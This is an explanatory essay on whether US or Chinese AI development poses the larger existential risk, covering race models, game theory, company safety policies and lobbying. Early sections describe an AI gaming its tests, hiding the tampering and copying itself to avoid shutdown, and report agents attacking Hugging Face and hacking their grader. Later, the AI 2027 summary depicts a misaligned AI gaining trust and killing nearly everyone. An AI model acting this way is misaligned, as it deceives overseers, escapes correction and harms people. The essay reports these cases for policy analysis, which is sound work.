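# Does the United States or China pose the larger existential risk from AI?

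## What the question means

Commentators disagree about whether AI development in the United States or in China puts humanity's survival, or its freedom, at greater risk. In autumn 2026, some feared a Chinese lead above all. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that hurried safety laws would lose the AI race to China and so threaten every American, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Others feared the rush to develop AI, which they blamed chiefly on American companies and officials. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) wanted the two countries to make AI safety a shared priority and stop competing for dominance.

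Many people hold parts of both views. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, called that September for the whole industry to slow down because he worried about losing control of AI. In the same essay, he said he wanted to keep the democracies as far ahead of the autocracies as possible. China's Foreign Ministry responded that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance, CBS News reported. Since one person can hold both of Amodei's positions, "which country is the larger risk?" probably combines three questions, and separating them requires a few terms.

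### Extinction and permanent dictatorship

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second part matters for this question because it covers a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove, even if everyone lived. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

The route to extinction that worries people most is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The most commonly suspected cause is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing its aims into it directly. They repeatedly adjust it to score better on tasks, and it may end up pursuing a high score instead of what the score was meant to measure.

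Suppose a company trains an AI to run its research and rewards it whenever an experiment succeeds. The AI learns to pursue passing results, and the easiest way to get them is to tamper with the tests. Engineers would switch it off if they noticed, so it hides the tampering and copies itself onto computers elsewhere. By the time people understand what has happened, they can't shut down all the copies.

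A small and clumsy version of this has already occurred. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and that they also tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but nowhere near extinction. The existential argument needs the further claim that the harm from the same fault in a far more capable system would have no such limit.

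Loss of control can happen without a revolt. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) also describes a slower path, in which AI systems replace people in one economic, political and social function after another until people have no meaningful control left.

In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, said the median AI researcher surveyed sees something like a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if development continues. The program also presents the view of Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown. A survey median measures opinion rather than the danger itself, but it does show that the worry has spread well beyond a few activists.

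LeCun has a different fear, "capture and centralized control of AI". Its extreme form is lock-in, in which a political order becomes permanent. Every dictator so far has depended on soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom can refuse orders or change sides. AI could end that dependence. A ruler could use software to read every message in the country and drones to fire on crowds, with no human generals who could mutiny, and AI administrators could keep carrying out his instructions after his death. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei lists four tools of this sort: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI mass surveillance, personalised propaganda kept up for years, and AI that advises on strategy.

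A regime like that in one country would be a catastrophe for its people, but other countries might outlast it. Lock-in is existential only if the regime can also subdue nearly everyone else.

### AGI, superintelligence and the race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. President Trump has used "superintelligence" more loosely, to mean AI in general, as when he called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" in a November 2026 speech in Shenzhen, reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The arguments about existential risk depend on the older, stronger sense.

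A superintelligence might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that is, superiority so great that the owner could impose its will on every rival. Amadori and colleagues lay out the reasoning of those who expect this:

1. AI systems become able to do most or all of the work of AI research, so progress no longer waits on human researchers.
2. Whoever gets there first pulls away. A lead (how far one side's best AI is ahead of the other's, usually counted in months) now widens by itself.
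3. The leader turns its AI to weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, or missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
4. It can then disarm its rivals cheaply, shut down their AI programmes and stay on top for good.

Every step is open to doubt. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in one model becomes military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide wars. A commenter on the forum essay *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* calls the idea of a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined". The commenter finds a large but not overwhelming advantage more plausible, perhaps from industrial capacity alone, and adds that the weaker side could still respond with nuclear weapons. Nobody has tested any of this, so much of the dispute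 rests on conjecture.

The chain also leads to two opposite conclusions. People who think the owners of a superintelligence can keep it under control conclude that the right side must get it first, while those who think nobody will manage to control it conclude that getting it first means dying with everyone else. Amadori and colleagues call these views the dominance and extinction doctrines, and find that their proponents largely agree about how fast AI will improve. A third group expects AI to transform the economy without either disarming nuclear powers or killing anyone, so for them most of the existential question does not arise. Bauschard asks the first group why they assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to overcome every other source of national strength.

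The race dynamic is the pressure on each developer or state to be less cautious because a rival might get ahead. For example, a company that wants two more months to test a model might release it early after hearing that a competitor will release next week. The Singapore lecturer Alex Capri compares the race between states to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of falling victim to the other. The rival can also be domestic. Amodei describes commercial incentives that drive a "race to the bottom", and American companies would face those incentives even if China had no AI industry.

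### Three questions in one

With these terms in hand, "which country is the larger risk?" comes apart as follows:

- (a) Which country is likelier to build an uncontrollable system first?
- (b) If AI obeys its owners, whose control would be worse?
- (c) Which country's change of conduct would reduce the total risk most?

The answer to (a) depends on which country is likely to build superintelligence first and on how likely that country is to lose control of it. People often argue about one of these as if it settled the other. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is an 85% chance that an American company builds the first superintelligence, and a 20% chance that it cannot control the result. Suppose China has the remaining 15%, and its developers would lose control 40% of the time. The risk of an American accident is then 17% (0.85 × 0.2) and of a Chinese one 6% (0.15 × 0.4). The American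 developers are half as likely to lose control of a superintelligence they build, but nearly three times as likely to cause the catastrophe, because they are more likely to build it first.

One common argument for an American win concerns only how likely each side is to fail. A commenter in the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* explains that if controlling a superintelligence is possible but takes real effort, and American laboratories are more likely to make that effort, then an American win lowers the chance that everyone dies. The commenter finds the premise about American laboratories reasonable but thinks it unlikely that control is possible at all with current methods, and if it isn't, the winner's nationality makes no difference.

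Question (b) takes control for granted and asks about politics and values, so the answer depends partly on what one thinks a good future is. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* considers a world led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and takes a fairly utilitarian view, counting only how well people's lives go. It finds some familiar objections to the Party less decisive over the long run than they seem, but grants that anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake will judge that future considerably worse. The comparison also needs an honest account of the American side. A commenter on *China won't win the AI race* thinks it is naive to suppose that American AGI would put "democracy" in charge, since it might just let whoever held office at that moment stay there forever.

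The last question, (c), is about leverage, meaning how each side's behaviour shifts the other's. This is what matters because hardly anyone gets to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China, as another commenter in the *Why is it worse* thread points out. The realistic choice is more like AGI in the United States with China either six to twelve months behind or three to six.

People disagree about how an American slowdown would affect China. Chinese companies may stay near the frontier largely by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. If so, an American slowdown slows both countries. *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* compares the American position to flooring the accelerator of a tow truck so that the car on the hook does not catch up, though it acknowledges judging this from the outside. If Chinese companies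 can go on without American help, a slowdown in the United States mostly shrinks its lead. Amodei therefore pairs his slowdown with measures against distillation and with export controls, which limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. In GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, likewise argues that the United States should build a lead and then use it to put safety first. But Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

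A South Korean official might think that American companies are well ahead and that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. She could consistently say that the fatal accident is most likely to happen in the United States and that China is the country whose orders she would least want an obedient superintelligence to follow. Her first answer applies if the AI obeys nobody, and her second if it obeys its owner. To say which country worries her more overall, she would also have to judge how likely each case is and how bad it would be.

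Public argument rarely separates the risk that AI escapes human control from the risk of how a country would use AI it does control. Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they be American than Chinese. That preference matters only if the robots follow orders, because their nationality would not protect anyone if they didn't. People who study the subject also mix up the two risks. One commenter in the *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* thread reports hearing the same person say at one time that a Chinese win would make an AI takeover likelier, and at another, in different company, that the trouble was Chinese values. Another participant openly gives both reasons, attributing about two fifths of the harm from a Chinese win to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three fifths to a worse future if no such takeover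 happens. These are forum remarks and the fractions are guesses, but they show that an answer to the combined question has to cover both risks and how much each contributes.

### A short history of the dispute

The present rivalry dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and an article sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea from that point and attributes much of its spread to company lobbying. In 2023 an open letter with many prominent signatories asked for a six-month halt on training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but the laboratories did not stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness"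 that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race" and opened it by stating that the United States was in a race for "global dominance in AI".

By then Washington had accepted the case for racing, not the case for pausing. The case for pausing returned in 2026 in a milder form that Amodei calls pacing, which means slowing the gains in AI capability without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for anyone to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. Alexandr Wang has changed his position more than most. In January 2025, as head of the data company Scale AI, he bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that "America Must Win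 the AI War". In November 2026, as Meta's AI chief, he warned that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence and urged the whole industry off its "default path", as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In Shenzhen the same month, Trump said that AI needed careful watching and that he would allow nothing to "control or stifle" it.

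## How a race raises the chance of catastrophe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a small mathematical model of an AI race. The model predates the AI systems in the present dispute and names no country. It is still a good starting point because it shows which factors make haste dangerous, and because both people who want a long American lead and people who want to end the race can use its results.

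### Cutting corners to win

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it's safe, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

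Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's margin in capability is Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what undercutting is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. The follower therefore refrains from undercutting only if

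s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Below that cap, the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

In a race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, if both teams began with complete safety, the leader would win and the follower would get 0.5. But the follower could lower its safety to 0.79, win, and get 0.79 instead. The leader would then lower its own safety to 0.98 to stay in front, the follower would cut again, and so on. The cuts stop with the leader at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2, because the follower can then expect 0.2 whether it undercuts the leader or not. The leader wins with a 60% chance of disaster, and both teams are far worse off than if they had kept complete safety.

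Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity at its maximum of 1, the chance is 80%. People who want the United States to pull further ahead of China can therefore cite the model, as can people who think hostility between the two countries is the real danger.

These remedies can work against each other. Only the follower's enmity affects the risk in the model, because the leader never has to decide whether to accept a rival's win. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how much Beijing would mind an American victory. Suppose export controls raise the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also convince Chinese leaders that losing would mean subjugation, which raises their enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The chance of disaster then rises slightly, from 60% to 62.5%. Nobody has measured either quantity for real countries, so we can't use the model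 to determine whether export controls help on balance, but it does show that the answer depends on how they affect enmity as well as the lead.

The two-team case also shows that one team can cause a disaster that the other made likely. The leader always wins, so any disaster is caused by the leader, but the leader is careless only because the follower would otherwise overtake it. If the leader is American and the follower Chinese, one could accurately describe the same 60% as either the risk of an American accident or the result of Chinese pressure.

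### More rivals and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also model races with more than two teams and races in which teams know less. They give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and the risk is lower in every version of the model.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams both choose complete safety. A third team raises the chance of disaster to 33%, and a fourth raises it to 50%. Extra teams add risk because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while a little extra speed is worth as much to it as before. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal.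 Extra teams then make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. With two teams and the same µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is just behind knows that a small cut in safety would win the race. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, but full publicity can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low.

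"Racing to the Precipice" treated it as realistic in 2013 that AI teams would not know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because organisations knew what resources they had but had no idea how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is less plausible now that companies compare their models with their rivals' on the day of release.

The model can treat each country as one team, or companies as teams that all dislike each other equally, but it can't combine the two. This omission matters for the United States and China because caution depends on the gap between the top two teams, whatever their nationality. If the top two are American companies a few weeks apart, a year's lead over China doesn't make either more careful.

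The model also leaves out espionage and war. A follower that can steal the leader's work can shrink the lead without having to cut back on its own safety, so some of the leader's work to get ahead helps its rival. A government that expected to lose might also bomb data centres or blockade the supply of chips, whereas the follower in the model can only race or lose.

Perhaps the most contested assumption is that any team willing to slow down enough can make its AI completely safe. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence would set the maximum value of s well below 1. A longer lead would then help only if the leader used the time to learn how to control one.

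### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Alex Capri compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, which implies that each side does better by racing whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise not to race wouldn't help, because each side would gain by breaking it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual excuse for building AGI in these terms: the builders would like to stop but can't, because someone worse would carry on.

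In an assurance game, or trust dilemma, each side still prefers to race if the other races, but unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to hold back if the other holds back. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. The assurance game payoffs below come from that paper, and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are invented for comparison.

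| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| One races alone | 5 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the left-hand column, racing alone (5) beats joint restraint (3), so restraint breaks down. In the right-hand column, racing alone (2) is much worse than joint restraint (10), so two states that trust each other have no reason to cheat. They don't need much trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one in nine. If joint restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman think treaty inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

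They put such a low value on racing alone because the usual case for it undermines itself. People want to race because they expect a superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If it would, rivals have a motive to attack before it is finished. The system would also have to improve extremely fast to give that advantage, and people are most likely to lose control during fast improvement. Even if the owner kept control, that much power in so few hands could destroy the democracy that racing was meant to protect.

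The argument works only if governments see the dangers this way, and Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government sees them and races anyway. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of ruin. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards Chinese military dominance as no better than extinction, so holding back carries a 20% risk of ruin, and it decides to build. If it had put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence at 5%, it would have held back, even with the same opinion of how dangerous the technology is.

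Some people would not consider the two kinds of ruin equally bad. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. A government that agreed with Compton would be much less frightened by the same 20%.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, calculate how bad losing control must look before the game changes. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. In a winner-takes-all race, they score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 0 and a catastrophe as −C. For two equally capable states that are moderately unsure whether anyone can build a superintelligence, their formulas give roughly these results:

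- If C is below 0.8, both states race.
- If C is between 0.8 and 2.2, each state pauses provided that the other does, which is the assurance game.
- If C is above 2.2, each state pauses even if the other keeps racing.

Human extinction would surely be a loss to a country of more than 2.2 times the value of victory, so the model appears to strongly favour a pause, though its thresholds depend heavily on its assumptions. If the states are more confident that superintelligence is possible, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9. The 15% is a judgement drawn from surveys of researchers. The model also ties the speed a state gains by racing to the safety it gives up, so it can't represent a government that thinks racing is both fast and nearly safe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence.

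Now suppose the states are unequal, and one is far enough ahead to win 82% of the time if both behave alike. With the original settings, the leading state should pause once C passes about 0.15, even if its rival races, because it would probably still win. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 1.9. Roussel and colleagues call the range between these values "Subversion". This result supports the American fear that China would exploit a pause, but it also implies that the country in front has the least reason to hurry.

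Their C is closely related to enmity, e, in the older model. A team's choices depend only on the spacing between its payoffs for a win, a loss and a disaster, so a state that comes to see disaster as much worse than losing has, in effect, a lower e, even if it dislikes its rival as much as ever. With C = 4, e is 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 is enough for complete safety.

A prisoner's dilemma therefore becomes an assurance game when both governments believe that a hurried superintelligence could easily escape control, that this would be far worse than coming second, and that coming second would be survivable. Each must also know that the other believes this. If Washington feared losing control while Beijing thought the danger was imaginary, Beijing would race, and Washington, expecting this, might race too. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to later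 work.

They do argue that official alarm is growing, citing the open letters of 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October and the international summit at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. That evidence is a little dated, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The American research organisation RAND has published work on both sides of this. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models states' choices. According to Roussel and colleagues, the model accounts for the money a state makes along the way and its beliefs about costs and timing. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds existential risks that accumulate as the race goes on, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

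Knowing what a rival is doing is valuable in an assurance game, which seems to conflict with the finding that information makes a race more dangerous. The effect probably depends on what a state learns. Proof that a rival has stopped is reassuring, but proof that it is two months behind gives the state a reason to speed up, and an inspector might learn both at once. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, think arms control is so rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to show that a state is complying also reveal things that threaten its security. Katzke and Futerman expect less trouble with superintelligence, because it would need enormous data centres that other countries can already see. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or learned to do it with much less computing power.

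### The race in published risk assessments

Models show how competition could affect safety, but evidence is needed to tell whether it does in practice. The best-known assessments of AI risk offer less of that evidence than one might expect, and none estimates how much the race itself adds to the chance of catastrophe.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, devotes a chapter to the AI race, alongside chapters on malicious use, accidents within organisations and rogue AI. It covers military competition between states and commercial competition between companies, and doesn't blame either the United States or China. Its evidence that competition lowers safety comes mostly from other industries. Ford rushed out the Pinto to compete with small imported cars, and its fuel tank was prone to catch fire in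 collisions. Boeing rushed the 737 Max to keep up with Airbus, and 346 people died in two crashes. These cases show that competition can kill customers even in industries with regulators and courts, but not how often it does, because nobody collects examples of competing firms that built safe cars.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says competition gives developers an incentive to spend less time and money on testing and safeguards. It does not single out the United States or China as the greater danger. It reports that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI, and it does not give a figure.

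*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, names both countries, though its companies are fictional. OpenBrain, an American company, is only about two months ahead of its Chinese rival DeepCent, partly because China has stolen one of OpenBrain's models. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their newest system is misaligned, and a small committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

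The story has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because China is so close behind. The AI's successors win everyone's trust, build a robot economy and kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and OpenBrain returns to a weaker system that is easier to monitor. The US government protects the lead by combining the other American companies' computing power with OpenBrain's, and the researchers build a superintelligence that obeys. Humanity survives, and a handful of people control the superintelligence.

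The second ending resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model in that a longer lead allows more caution. But it is a story, and the committee's choices reflect what the authors thought was plausible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played companies and governments. These exercises give some evidence about how people behave in a game, but weaker evidence about how officials would behave with real lives at stake. The scenario gives no probability for either ending, and its authors say that the slower one is not a recommendation.

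*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (September 2025), a collection of papers that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, names the United States and China as the main competitors. Its contributors disagree about whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone has AGI.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), the most direct treatment of the question, argues that a country that races risks being overtaken, ending up at war and losing control.

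They also argue that the country that starts a race could be overtaken. At most one country can win, and an American government that goads China into competing might end up under the Chinese dominance it was trying to prevent.

They argue that a race makes war more likely by speeding up the automation of weapons, which leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go into a war expecting to win. And if a state feared that a rival's AI might soon find its submarines and so weaken its nuclear deterrent, it could strike first, even if the fear was unfounded. Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis to begin.

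Rendall and colleagues also give reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a nuclear war over it, but the same complacency would make them careless about losing control of it.

They consider loss of control the new risk. Past arms races could end in defeat or war, but the weapons had no aims of their own. They expect a race to leave less time, money and staff for research on misalignment, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The outcome for everybody could depend on the least cautious developer.

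They think only Washington is promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that China does not yet seem determined to join one, though it may feel forced to if the idea takes hold. They don't estimate a probability themselves, and the figures they cite are about the technology rather than the race. For example, in a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

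Their evidence that competition lowers safety effort is thin. Much of it is earlier theoretical work, including Armstrong and colleagues' model. They also cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects to build AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns, but such people could exist without a race. It is more telling that critics of regulation, including the Trump administration, openly give the risk of falling behind as a reason to oppose it. This shows that competition affects the rules, but not yet that it affects what happens inside laboratories.

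They also quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. Wang co-wrote this warning within a few months of his newspaper advertisement.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who supports an American lead, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would give the United States time to spend on safety when it mattered most. This holds in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader always uses its whole lead to be more cautious. Rendall and colleagues object that a real leader would have to want to do this, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned. AI companies have at least written down what they would do with a lead.

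### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several AI companies publish policies on the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Some of these policies now let the company lower its standards if competitors don't have similar ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, then announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

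Anthropic made a larger change. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, it promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company cannot commit to following the industry-wide standards on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety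 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- If all its serious competitors can make strong safety arguments of their own, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay if it has to.
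- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

What it promises to do when it is ahead is close to what the leader does in *Racing to the Precipice*, which is to be exactly as careful as its lead allows. It also promises to match careful competitors, as a player should in an assurance game. The appendix contains no promise to delay when the race is close and the competitors are careless, which is when the paper's model gives the highest chance of disaster.

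This is better evidence than the Pinto, because a leading AI company itself cites competition as its reason for promising less. But a company can promise less without doing less work on safety. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and the new policy added public risk reports and outside reviews. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on competitors.

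People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that gives its author's personal views and not the company's, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that the changes abandoned many promises, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Both can be right, since a promise with an escape clause still has some value until the company uses the clause. Competition may also have been partly a convenient explanation for dropping a promise the company would have found hard to keep anyway.

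The appendix gives no probability and refers only to competitors, not countries, so OpenAI or Google could trigger it as easily as the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also says that Anthropic will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Even though Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, one may not know whether the other is holding back.

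## The case that the United States is driving the danger

If competition makes developers less careful, it matters who is competing with whom. Some critics of American policy think that the competition is mostly among American companies, and that Chinese companies move at whatever pace the Americans set. Their argument has four steps:

1. American companies build the most capable AI systems. *Why America Wins*, an essay from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts this down to computing power: "in the end, it all comes down to compute".
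2. These companies race mainly against each other. Amadori and colleagues quote a statement of this view, that the race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies".
3. Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, so faster work in the United States also speeds up China. According to Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, they "advance primarily at the pace of U.S. companies".
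4. American restraint would therefore slow the whole field. "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down," Hyams writes.

The argument doesn't require a favourable view of the Chinese government. Someone could think Chinese control of a superintelligence would be far worse than American control and still accept all four steps, because those steps are only about which country sets the pace of AI development.

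### American companies as each other's rivals

Few people dispute that American companies are ahead. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the United States has ten times as much computing power as China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the best chips, and it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. Since 2022, Washington has banned TSMC from selling advanced chips to China. According to *Why America Wins*, smuggling and legal loopholes weakened the ban, but it still limits what Chinese companies can do.

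If anyone builds an uncontrollable system in the next few years, it will probably be an American company, because American companies are ahead. Their lead doesn't show that they are more reckless than Chinese companies. Showing that would require comparing their precautions with those Chinese companies would take with equally capable systems, which Chinese companies don't have yet.

A long lead over China gives an American company little room for caution if an American rival is close behind. Anthropic's decision to loosen its promise to pause is consistent with a race mainly among American companies, since its policy mentions competitors without specifying where they are.

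The passage that Amadori and colleagues quote goes further and calls the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and the passage points out that almost only people in the West promote the stronger versions of the story. But two races can go on at once. A company might worry about an American rival's release next week while officials in Washington worry about China's progress next year, and that worry about China can keep officials from slowing the companies down. Transformer recounts a January 2025 report by the news site Axios that President Biden's senior officials came back to China in every background conversation with its reporters.

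If the race were mainly between the two countries, slowing it would take an agreement with Beijing, but Congress could slow a race among American companies with a law that bound all of them. The main argument against such a law is that China would take the lead, and American AI companies have made that argument for years.

### How companies used the race with China

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, examines how technology companies have used the idea of a race with China to seek government money and lighter rules. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper, and Liu summarised much of it for Transformer, which Hashim edits.

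In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, a reference to the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start its own Manhattan Project for AGI.

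Other companies also argued that regulation would help China get ahead. In 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused the data of millions of Facebook users, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, California considered SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, though not necessarily because of the China argument.

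In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Loosening those restrictions would save OpenAI money, but it is hard to see why the survival of democracy would depend on it.

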